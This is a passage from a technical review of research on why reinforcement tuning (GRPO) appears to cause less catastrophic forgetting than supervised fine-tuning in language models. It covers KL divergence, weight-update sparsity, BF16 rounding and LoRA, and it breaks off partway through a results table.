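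The best evidence for the law is a test in which SFT beat reinforcement. The task is small enough to calculate "oracle" labels, which come from the mix of answers that is always right and as close as possible to the original network's. As in the letter example, this mix keeps the old proportions among the right answers and drops the wrong ones. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than GRPO did. In another test, SFT on labels produced by a GRPO-tuned network matched GRPO's trade-off. In this setting, then, the damage depended on which answers the network learned to give, and the algorithm mattered only because it influenced those answers.

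In language models the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in estimating both quantities, noting that the errors average zero. This is poor support, because the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero. The explanation is still plausible, because researchers can calculate KL exactly for a network with ten possible outputs but can only estimate it from sampled answers for a language model.

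They also say they can't explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old ones. Their miniature task provides a clue but not an explanation. They compared each training step with the direction in weight space that would most increase errors on clothing. Steps that caused a larger divergence on digits tended to point more in that direction.

### Where the law breaks down

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two smallest models and got a much noisier result. They estimated KL(initial‖trained) from 100 test prompts per task and found a correlation of 0.52 with the drop on other tasks, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Their measurements for the three methods are below, with the divergence in nats and the drop in percentage points.

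| Model and training task | SFT on own earlier answers: KL / drop | SFT on a larger model's answers: KL / drop | GRPO: KL / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
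| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, the law's predictions are no better than chance. In four of the six rows, the version that diverged more from the original model forgot less.

Divergence predicts losses even less reliably across tasks. Llama moved 70.6 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen moved 3.0 nats under SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Some of this mismatch is an artefact of answer length. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so tasks with longer answers tend to produce larger figures, and pooling the tasks probably makes the correlation look weaker than it would be within each one. But length can't explain the reversals within a row,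 where both models answered the same questions. The law separates GRPO from SFT well but is a poor guide for choosing between two SFT runs.

### Two bell curves

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the shape of the distribution as well as how far it moves. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which becomes large wherever the target contains answers that the model hardly ever gives. This pushes the model to cover everything in the target (mode-covering). Reinforcement minimises KL(model‖target), which counts only the answers the model does give, so the model can settle on one cluster of good answers and ignore the others (mode-seeking). By this reasoning, SFT should forget less than reinforcement, but the experiments show the opposite.

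To find out why, the researchers replaced the language model with a probability distribution over a single number. The ideal result has two humps. One, centred on −3 with 75% of the probability, represents the model's existing knowledge. The other, centred on 3.5 with the remaining 25%, represents the new task. The SFT version learns from samples of the new hump, while the reinforcement version learns from its own samples. The researchers trained each version until its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measured how much overlap with the old hump it had lost.

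If the model starts as a single bell curve over the old hump, SFT forgets less. The curve can only slide and widen, so it has to leave the old task to reach the new one, and it loses 0.64 of the overlap under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement. Reinforcement forgets less if the model starts with two curves, a large one near the old hump and a small spare one at 0.5. It slides the spare curve across to the new task and barely changes the large one. SFT first stretches the spare curve towards the new examples, then takes probability from the old hump to cover them, which loses 0.12 of the overlap.

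In the runs just described, the spare curve started 3 units from its destination. When the researchers increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, reinforcement also began to cause forgetting. For the insurer, a nearby target would be a category that the model already picks for one such letter in ten, and a distant one would be a category from the company's own code book that the model has never used.

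The simulation explains how reinforcement could preserve old abilities, but it is weak evidence that this happens in a language model. The result depends on assuming a spare curve, and Chen and colleagues say only that several modes are arguably a closer match to practice. In the SFT run that showed forgetting, they also set the learning rate 15 times as high as for reinforcement, because at the lower rate SFT didn't reach the new hump in 1,000 steps.

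A more basic difference is that the simulation has no prompts, so old knowledge and the new task share a single probability distribution, and a gain in one can directly reduce the other. In a language model, each prompt has its own probability distribution over answers. Training on claim letters can affect answers to chemistry questions only through shared weights, which the simulation leaves out.

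### Which part of GRPO does the work?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers, lowers the probability of wrong ones, weights answers by their advantage and often adds a KL penalty. Removing these features one at a time shows which of them matter for retention.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers on their chemistry task by comparing GRPO and ordinary SFT with two other methods. One was a version of REINFORCE that gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on right answers freshly sampled from the model. The other was SimPO, which trains a model to prefer a supplied right answer to a supplied wrong one. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO even though it ignores wrong answers, and SimPO behaved much like SFT even though it trains against them. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, reached a given accuracy with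 less divergence. Lambert takes this to mean that the source of the data accounts for the whole difference, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one task and one model with 3 billion weights.

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and got a similar balance of gains and drops, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, without an advantage estimate. Models trained this way learned less, and on Countdown Llama 3.1 8B gained only 7.5 points, against 60.4 with GRPO. They also forgot little, but that proves nothing by itself, because models usually forget little when they haven't learned much.

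The most useful comparison is Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, because SFT and REINFORCE gained almost the same amount there. SFT gained 10.4 points and lost 29.2 elsewhere, while REINFORCE gained 11.9 and lost nothing. REINFORCE did less well on instruction following. On IFEval, it gained Qwen 5.7 points and lost 2.9 elsewhere, while SFT gained 24.2 and lost 5.6, so SFT lost less per point gained. Llama lost 7.7 points elsewhere under REINFORCE on the same task, more than double its loss under GRPO. Training on the model's own answers explains most of these results, but the other parts of GRPO seem to help when the task is to follow instructions.

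### Answers that go stale

In the table above, the drops after SFT on a model's own earlier answers are mostly severe, which suggests that training on a model's own answers isn't enough to preserve what it knew. This is hard to reconcile with the forgetting law, because sampling from the original model and keeping the right answers produces exactly the distribution that the law treats as ideal. Training on that distribution beat GRPO in the digit experiment, but Llama 3.2 1B moved nearly ten times as far when it learned from such answers on MMLU as it did under GRPO.

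The likely reason is that five attempts per prompt, all made before training, are a poor substitute for a distribution. In the letter example, the ideal mix of right answers is 75% A and 25% B. Five right answers drawn from that mix have a 24% chance of all being A, and a model that learned to reproduce those five would never answer B again. The problem is far greater with full written answers, because each saved answer is one of an enormous number the model might have written. SFT keeps raising the probability of those exact answers for as long as training continues.

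Fresh answers don't have this effect. Suppose the model is already always right on some prompt, so that every answer it samples passes. Raising the probability of each sampled answer sounds as if it would change the model, but averaged over the model's own distribution the updates cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

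Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises a quantity fastest. The less likely an answer is, the less often it comes up, but the larger the relative push it gets each time. These pushes add up to zero because the probabilities must add up to one. They stop cancelling as soon as the answers come from an older version of the model.

This would predict that SFT forgets less if its answers are replaced as the model changes, and Chen and colleagues found that it does. They tested Iterative-SFT, which generates new answers at each epoch, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, for IFEval and MMLU, training until it matched the accuracy of SFT on a larger model's answers. It forgot little or no more than GRPO did. SFT on answers that a model had written during a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Refreshing the answers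 once per epoch takes much less compute than sampling new ones at every step.

None of these tests shows that fresh answers are necessary. Joshi and colleagues kept old abilities intact with fixed answers and carefully chosen settings, and they dispute that retention requires on-policy training.

### The rival explanation: no news, no update

Lai and colleagues attribute the stability to prompts on which GRPO learns nothing because all the sampled answers earn the same reward. This happens when the model has already mastered a prompt or when the prompt is far beyond it. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer in both cases. Lai and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore avoids many updates that would teach the model little and might disturb what it knows.

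They had first ruled out the KL penalty and reasoning before answering as explanations. Removing the KL penalty barely changed average accuracy, which was 59.4% without reasoning and 60.0% with it.

To test their idea, the researchers sorted training questions by whether the original model ever answered them correctly in a set of attempts. Training went smoothly on questions the model sometimes got right. On questions it never got right, accuracy rose at first and then fell. A mixture of the two worked about as well as the easier questions alone. This shows that GRPO needs questions the model can sometimes answer, but the experiment tracked accuracy during training and didn't measure forgetting.

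Lai and colleagues then built a method that removes the hopeless questions before training, which kept between 37% and 81% of the data depending on the task. The average loss from the peak rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, still well below the 10.4 of SFT. This fits poorly with the explanation that GRPO is stable because it ignores such questions, since removing questions that produced almost no updates should have made little difference to forgetting. They note that some questions become learnable later in training, so the filter discarded material that GRPO would have used.

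Other groups have contested this account, partly because they understood it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as attributing the effect to the wrong answers that GRPO makes less likely, and Chen and colleagues as attributing it to one particular formula for the advantage. Their REINFORCE experiments are evidence against both versions. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues say that selective updating is a property of reward training in general.

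The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers suggest. When every sampled answer is right, plain REINFORCE still adjusts the weights, but the adjustments cancel on average, as the equation above shows. GRPO makes them exactly zero for each group, which also removes the noise. Once the model has mastered a prompt, neither method changes it further on average, whereas SFT on fixed answers does.

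### Inside the network

Output probabilities may not show what changes inside a model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) instead examines attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Qwen 2.5 3B has 576 of them.

The researchers wanted to know which heads the model relies on to answer chemistry questions. They ran the model on one question while replacing the activity of some heads with activity recorded on an altered question, for example one about a different molecule. A search procedure then looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of heads whose replacement would change the answer to a chosen target answer. They ran this search on the original model, one tuned by SFT and one tuned by reinforcement.

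The original circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 and included 52% of the original heads, while the reinforcement model's had about 296 and included 68%. In runs that reached high accuracy on the new task, the gap widened with training. SFT kept 63.5% of the original heads after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement kept 69.8% and then 72.5%.

A random choice of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 would include about 51%, so the SFT figure of 52% is barely above chance. Either SFT almost completely reorganised the heads the model uses for chemistry, or the search picks somewhat different heads each time it runs. Repeating the search on the untuned model would help to tell which. The circuits also come from chemistry questions, the task the model was learning, so they are weak evidence about the heads used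 for coding or common sense.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the reinforcement model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model did, even though its output had moved further from the original model's. They present this as a sign that KL doesn't reliably predict forgetting. The result doesn't directly test the law, because they describe measuring the divergence on the old tasks, while the law concerns prompts from the new one. They also describe producing the reinforcement model by continuing to train the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement. If so, the extra heads in the second circuit may have come back after SFT had displaced them, which would be evidence that reinforcement repaired old abilities rather than preserved them. The result also rests on a single model and a single task.

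### Strategies the model already has

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* analyzes models at a level between output probabilities and attention heads. It divides answering into two steps, in which the model picks a strategy, such as algebra or an exhaustive search through cases, and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes how likely the model is to pick each strategy for that problem, and the change carries over to other problems in proportion to how similar they are in the model's internal representation.

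Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves what happens if training runs to its end. If twenty training problems are all equally similar to one another and each can be solved by algebra or by search, reinforcement with a vanishingly small KL penalty keeps both strategies in their original proportions, because the grader accepts both. SFT on example answers that always use algebra eliminates search. The SFT model then can't solve a later problem that requires search, while the reinforcement model still might.

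The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because reinforcement keeps only the strategies that work on the most training problems, after weighting for similarity. If search fails on one of the twenty problems and algebra works on all of them, then in the limit reinforcement eliminates search as well. Real training stops long before that limit. Still, the theorem implies that reinforcement makes a model forget an older task whenever the strategies it keeps are useless for that task.

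Samples from a real model are consistent with this narrowing. The researchers tuned Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, then had the original and tuned models answer each of 240 questions 16 times. Another language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after tuning. On one programming problem, the original model used three approaches and the tuned model used the same one all 16 times. About 13% of the tuned model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model could use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers. The analysis didn't include an SFT model, so it covers only the reinforcement learning half of the theorem's contrast.

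In an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), which Lambert describes, SFT preserved little beyond what its examples contained. The researchers trained a model to follow written directions through city streets using "north" and "east", then tested it with "left" and "right". The untuned model chose the correct move 80.8% of the time. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised that to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%. The model could handle left and right before training, but none of the training examples required that ability.

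The strategy paper's own GPQA-Diamond scores include a counterexample, since SFT beat GRPO for the Qwen model. It scored 42.4% on these science questions before tuning, 47.3% after GRPO on mathematics (49.7% with some coding problems mixed in), and 56.1% after SFT on mathematics. The paper's explanation is that the strategies of the teacher, Qwen3-32B, probably resembled those the smaller Qwen model already had and were also useful for science. After SFT on the same examples, Gemma-3-12B fell from 38.1% to 32.8%, against 35.9% after GRPO. The explanation fits both results, but the researchers proposed it afterwards and didn't measure how closely teacher and student strategies matched.

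GRPO on mathematics also lowered the Qwen model's scores, from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval and from 30.9% to 22.7% on tool use. One tool-use task was to request five facts about axolotls with a single call to an external program. The original model made the call and stopped. The tuned model made the same call, then invented a continuation of the exchange and repeated the call, which the scoring program marked wrong. Gemma's tool-use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6% after the same kind of training, so the effect of reinforcement, like that of SFT, depends on the starting model.

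Some of the large SFT losses in this experiment can't reflect lost knowledge. Both SFT models fell from 42.2% and 36.7% to 0.0% on a set of science questions, even though one of them had gained nearly 14 points on the harder GPQA. The researchers tested the SFT models with extended reasoning switched on and allowed 4,096 tokens per answer on the science set, compared with 32,768 on GPQA. The tuned models may have reached the token limit before giving an answer, or given it in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

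## Does reinforcement tuning change fewer weights, and does that explain anything?

Another possible explanation for the retention gap is that reinforcement tuning changes only a small share of a model's weights, which might be enough to preserve old abilities. The main evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares pairs of publicly released models, one saved just before a stage of training and one just after, and measures update sparsity, the share of weights with the same value in both.

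| Training method | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that this might be why reinforcement tuning preserves old abilities better, though they didn't measure forgetting.

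GRPO, PPO and PRIME train on answers the model has just written. DPO and KTO are preference methods that train off-policy, on a fixed collection of answers marked as better or worse. They still have the two highest sparsity figures in the table, so an update can be sparse without fresh sampling.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training leaves most weights unchanged as long as the data resemble what the model would write itself. Developers usually run SFT on similar material before DPO or KTO, so the answers are already familiar to the model. When DPO used unfamiliar answers, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. SFT on correct answers the model had written left 91.2% unchanged. The KL penalty and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) made almost no difference, and GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with them and 68.8% without.

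### Training only the weights that change

In the models that the group examined layer by layer, reinforcement tuning changed a similar share of the entries in nearly every weight matrix, except in the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The matrices of changes were also nearly full rank, meaning that they had almost as many independent directions as their size allows (between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum).

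The researchers then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered to training. They trained a model, listed the weights that had changed, then went back to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights in the second model matched the first, and with PRIME 90.5% did. The second model was at least as accurate on every test. With DPO, the average over five reasoning tests rose from 40.3% to 41.9%. With PRIME, the score on MATH500 rose from 69.8% to 72.2%, or 12 more problems out of 500.

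So the frozen weights weren't needed to learn the task. Freezing them doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed for training, because the list of weights comes from a complete training run. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that all the weights in the two models matched to within 0.0001, but that tolerance is loose. The models store their weights in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values are only 0.00006 apart around 0.01, the size of a typical weight. Such a weight could differ by a full step between the two models and still count as the same.

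Separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights. When two runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The group took this as a sign that a pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork, but the overlap may have a more ordinary explanation in the way computers store numbers.

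### How rounding hides small changes

BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 0.5 and 1 they are about 0.0039 apart, so a weight of 0.5 must increase by about 0.002 before its rounded value changes. The spacing shrinks for smaller numbers. As a rule of thumb, rounding to BF16 removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight.

Nearly all language-model training uses the Adam optimizer or a variant of it, which changes each weight by

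$$\Delta w = \eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. (The gradient measures how the training objective responds to a small change in the weight.) If the gradient has a steady value g, then m is g and √v is the size of g, so the weight moves by η whether the gradient is large or small.

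In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) prove that no step can exceed 10η with common default settings. Under those settings, v gives every past gradient at least a hundredth of the weight that m gives it, so v is at least m²/100. They tried to approach the limit with an artificial sequence of gradients, a long run of nearly zero values followed by sudden large ones, and reached only 6.57η.

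A typical learning rate in reinforcement tuning is 0.000003. At that rate, a weight of 0.5 needs about 650 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value rises, but the runs in Miahi and Belilovsky's main measurements lasted 400 steps. A weight of 0.01 needs a change of about 0.00004, which takes about 13 steps.

Those runs used GRPO to train five open models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value. This is mostly because between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights, depending on the model, were too large for one ordinary step to change their BF16 value.

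Training systems usually keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, a much more precise 32-bit format, and round it to BF16 each time the model runs. Updates too small to change the BF16 weights add up in the FP32 copy and may eventually change the rounded values. This is why 99% of weights can be unchanged after a single step but perhaps only 70% after a whole run. If a system keeps only BF16 weights, it permanently loses these small updates.

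Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same training steps in different formats, using a 30-billion-weight Qwen model tuned with GRPO:

| Number format | Weights unchanged after one step |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.54% |
| FP16 | 97.57% |
| BF16 | 99.39% |
| FP8 | 99.93% |

Training had changed almost every weight, and the apparent sparsity depended on the precision at which the researchers compared the weights. In BF16, they found that 99.3% to 99.4% of weights stayed the same with five kinds of reinforcement set-up, and at least 98% did in models of up to 671 billion weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also found that only 1% to 3% of stored weights changed per step in several model families. Both groups, like Miahi and Belilovsky, wanted to send smaller updates between the machines that train a model and those that sample its answers, and for that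 purpose it doesn't matter why the stored weights stay the same.

Miahi and Belilovsky also trained on answers sampled from earlier versions of the model. Even when the model updated 32 times between rounds of sampling, more than 98.5% of weights kept their BF16 values at each step. This fits with the high figures for DPO and KTO.

If rounding is responsible, SFT appears to change more weights mainly because developers run it at higher learning rates. A weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps to change visibly at a learning rate of 0.000003, but only four at 0.00001, the lowest rate that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for SFT on language models. At 0.0000005, the rate Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO runs, it needs nearly 80. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005, so reinforcement runs tend to use rates at which rounding hides most changes. Comparing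 released models therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of its usual learning rate.

When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in FP32 instead of BF16, the models performed identically but the weight updates were no longer sparse. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate in reinforcement tuning also removed most of the sparsity.

### What remains after correcting for rounding

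Zhu and colleagues still think that reinforcement tuning differs from SFT in an important way, but they first corrected the count. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. BF16 values smaller than about 0.002 lie closer together than that, so real changes in small weights went uncounted. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat their count with a much stricter tolerance. The share of weights counted as unchanged falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for KTO and from 80.8% to 52.5% for PPO, but barely changes for GRPO on DeepSeekMath.

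Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored BF16 value stayed the same. On a newer set of models, SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement tuning left between 36% and 92%. Their fairest comparison used two models tuned from the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model to similar skill in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement tuning left 68.3%. A smaller model had only 38.4% of its weights unchanged after more than 3,000 reinforcement steps, as one would expect if updates too small to alter the stored values gradually add up.

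They explain the remaining difference in three stages, which they call gates. The first is that a reinforcement update changes the model's answers only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move. They prove that if one step changes the answers by a KL divergence of K, the step's length in weight space is at most about

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \leq \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where μ is a lower bound on how sharply the answers respond to a change in the weights. The inequality holds for any small step, however, including an SFT step at a low learning rate.

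The second gate, the distinctive part of the theory, concerns direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits a weight matrix into components that each turn one input pattern into one output pattern with a certain strength. The strongest components are the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing these would alter the model's behaviour sharply, so reinforcement's small steps mostly change other directions, whereas SFT targets the principal ones. The third gate is rounding, which hides many of the resulting small changes.

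Several measurements agree with this picture. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. In a representative layer, SFT turned the principal directions by more than 10 degrees and reinforcement by less than half a degree. The comparison favours reinforcement, though, because SFT started from the raw pretrained model and so had more to change, while reinforcement started from the model that SFT had produced.

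Shen and colleagues also studied on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades every token of a smaller model's answers. It left 51.6% of weights unchanged, compared with 8.1% for SFT and 77.2% for reinforcement tuning. Distillation and reinforcement tuning both trained the model on its own answers, so the sampling can't explain the gap between them. The researchers attribute the gap to the stronger model's token-by-token signal, which produces larger updates than a single score for a whole answer.

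In their counts, reinforcement tuning visibly changed 27.8% of the weights, and 73.5% of the changed weights were among the smallest 30% in the model. It therefore changed about two-thirds of the smallest weights and a tenth of the others. The same calculation for SFT gives about 99% of the smallest and 90% of the others. Both methods visibly change small weights more often, as rounding would cause. Rounding would also explain why separate runs change the same weights, since the same ones are small each time.

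Zhu and colleagues tried to show that the model's structure steers the changes. They rotated and reshuffled the weights in two layers of a Qwen3 model without changing the model's answers, and ran reinforcement tuning on both the original and the altered model. In the two altered layers, the positions of the changed weights matched those in the original no more often than chance, while in the other layers they still matched well. This shows that the positions depend on the starting weights. It doesn't separate steering from rounding, because the rotation also changes which individual weights are small.

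Zhu and colleagues ran a stronger test by restricting which weights training could change. They froze the largest and most principal weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model and updated the other 70% or so. The model learned almost as well as under ordinary reinforcement tuning. When they allowed changes only to the principal weights, it learned worst of all the versions they tried. *GCPO* (2026) adds that bursts of change in the principal directions often come shortly before a fall in validation accuracy, and that accuracy falls further as those changes are amplified. So the location of changes seems to affect how well reinforcement works, but these experiments measured progress on the trained task and did not test whether the model kept its old abilities.

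Other evidence goes against a sharp divide between the methods. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 chains of released models, covering SFT and several kinds of reinforcement and preference training. The researchers compared the strengths of each matrix's routes before and after every stage, and the similarity always exceeded 0.9999 out of 1, even after SFT. This measure ignores a uniform strengthening of all the routes, so it could miss some of the changes that Zhu and colleagues detected. SFT often made larger changes, and the changes from a later reinforcement stage were nearly at right angles to those from the SFT stage before it. Otherwise, the researchers found no clear difference between the methods in the weights. Overall, there is much better evidence that the methods differ in how much they change the weights than in what kind of change they make.

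### Does the amount of change predict forgetting?

If sparse updates protected old abilities, FP32 training should have removed some of the protection, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw no difference in performance. Their small digit-and-clothing experiment compared other possible predictors of forgetting but did not score sparsity or rank. The weight changes in their experiments had no sparsity in FP32 and full rank under every method, so neither property could correlate with forgetting.

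The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting far less well than the KL divergence on the new task did, even when the changes that mattered most for the old task counted more heavily. Some networks forgot after small weight changes, while others changed a lot without forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a signal that would warn developers of forgetting while they tuned a full-sized language model, without testing its old abilities. They tracked the sum of the absolute weight changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single change, both in absolute terms and relative to the original weights. None of these differed noticeably between settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and settings that caused little, and the loss on the new task didn't distinguish them either. They report this in one sentence, without figures, and only for SFT and self-distillation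 fine-tuning, an on-policy relative of SFT, not for reinforcement tuning with a grader. Still, it suggests that the size of the weight changes is a poor guide to how much a tuned model has forgotten.

Mukherjee and colleagues' figures give another reason to doubt that sparse updates reliably preserve old abilities. In their experiments, SFT on correct answers that a model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, more than most of the reinforcement runs did. When Chen and colleagues used the same kind of SFT on their two smallest models, the models' scores on other tasks fell by 3 to 35 points. This isn't a controlled test, because the two groups used different models and probably different settings, and Chen and colleagues didn't publish sparsity figures.

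A count of changed weights also doesn't show which changes matter. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement tuning at the same learning rate and amount of data, then discarded a random part of each model's updates. The SFT model did about as well as before on six reasoning tests, and removing a small part even helped slightly. The reinforcement model got steadily worse as the discarded share grew. Many of SFT's weight changes apparently contribute nothing to the new task, so a dense update can be largely redundant. The experiment left open whether the redundant changes damage old abilities.

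### What this means for tuning through LoRA

Many developers don't tune all of a model's weights. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze the original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so the model runs on W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a LoRA of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA suits hosted services because they can keep one copy of the model and a small add-on for each customer.

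LoRA seems badly suited to reinforcement tuning. Full reinforcement tuning appears to produce sparse changes of nearly full rank, while LoRA produces a change of rank 16 at most that alters almost every entry of the matrix. An insurer that tunes with LoRA therefore can't expect most of the model's effective weights to stay exactly the same, whether it uses reinforcement or supervised tuning.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because rank counts every direction, however weak. Suppose a matrix of changes has one direction of strength 10 and 999 of strength 0.1. Its rank is 1,000, yet the first direction accounts for about 91% of the total squared strength. Stable rank is more informative. It divides the total squared strength by that of the strongest direction, which gives 1.1 here. Rounding alone can also raise the rank, because it erases some entries of a low-rank change and leaves an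 irregular pattern.

Shen and colleagues found that the stable rank of the weight changes fell during reinforcement tuning and rose during SFT. Limiting the changes to 16 directions didn't hurt on-policy distillation but made SFT worse. They didn't report that test for reinforcement tuning. *GeoRA* (2026) found that the part of the weights that reinforcement tuning tends to update has a compressible structure, while sparse random noise has none, so sparsity alone wouldn't make an update suitable for LoRA.

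However, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that the weight changes from reinforcement runs had one strong direction followed by a long tail of weaker ones, whose strength declined at a steady rate. Together, the weaker directions held more of the total strength than the leading one. A LoRA of very low rank would have to leave out most of that tail, which the model may or may not need.

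Direct tests suggest that it often doesn't need it, at least for the trained task:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites reports that LoRA matched full tuning in reinforcement, in one case even at minimal ranks.
- *SRPO* (2026), which combines reinforcement-style training on a model's own attempts with token-by-token guidance, reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full tuning on AIME 2024 with a rank of 128. Full tuning scored 73.3%, so the shortfall is about 1.6 points on a 30-question test.
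- Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the principal directions. PiSSA gave no clear benefit at any rate they tried, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early. That agrees with their theory, although the runs lasted only 200 steps.

None of these experiments measured forgetting. The evidence on LoRA and retention comes from SFT. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts a model's next-token probabilities less than full tuning does, and reduces forgetting. It also reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so a developer can't assume they will get this benefit.

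A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still forget a great deal, particularly when it learns several tasks in turn or from mixed sources. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that LoRA updates use far fewer directions than their rank allows. They added a small penalty that spreads the change over more of them. In tests on three models with mixed training data, the penalised versions predicted Wikipedia text better than ordinary LoRA at every rank from 16 upwards, which suggests that they kept more of their general language ability. If so, concentrating an update in a few directions doesn't in itself protect against forgetting, which weakens any argument that reinforcement tuning causes less forgetting because its changes have a low stable rank.

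For a customer of a LoRA-based service, the useful experiment would tune the same model by SFT and by reinforcement, using adapters of equal rank, then test the old abilities of both versions when they are equally accurate on the new task. Joshi and colleagues say their comparisons still need to be extended to low-rank tuning, among other settings.

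## Does the gap remain when supervised tuning is set up to retain old abilities?

Apart from *RL's Razor*, most early comparisons ran SFT at one or two settings per model. Joshi and colleagues asked how much of the reported forgetting came from those settings. They repeated several of the experiments, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size.

Shrinking the batches while lowering the learning rate gives the model more, smaller updates, so it can still change enough to learn the task. With 12,000 examples and two epochs, a batch size of 128 gives about 190 updates, while a batch size of 16 gives 1,500.

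### The GRPO comparison, run again

Joshi and colleagues tested four of the settings in which Chen and colleagues had found heavy forgetting. In each, they compared GRPO with a gentler SFT recipe and with the original SFT recipe, which they reconstructed as closely as they could. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on five others, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

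| Model and training task | SFT, original recipe: gain / drop | SFT, gentler recipe: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
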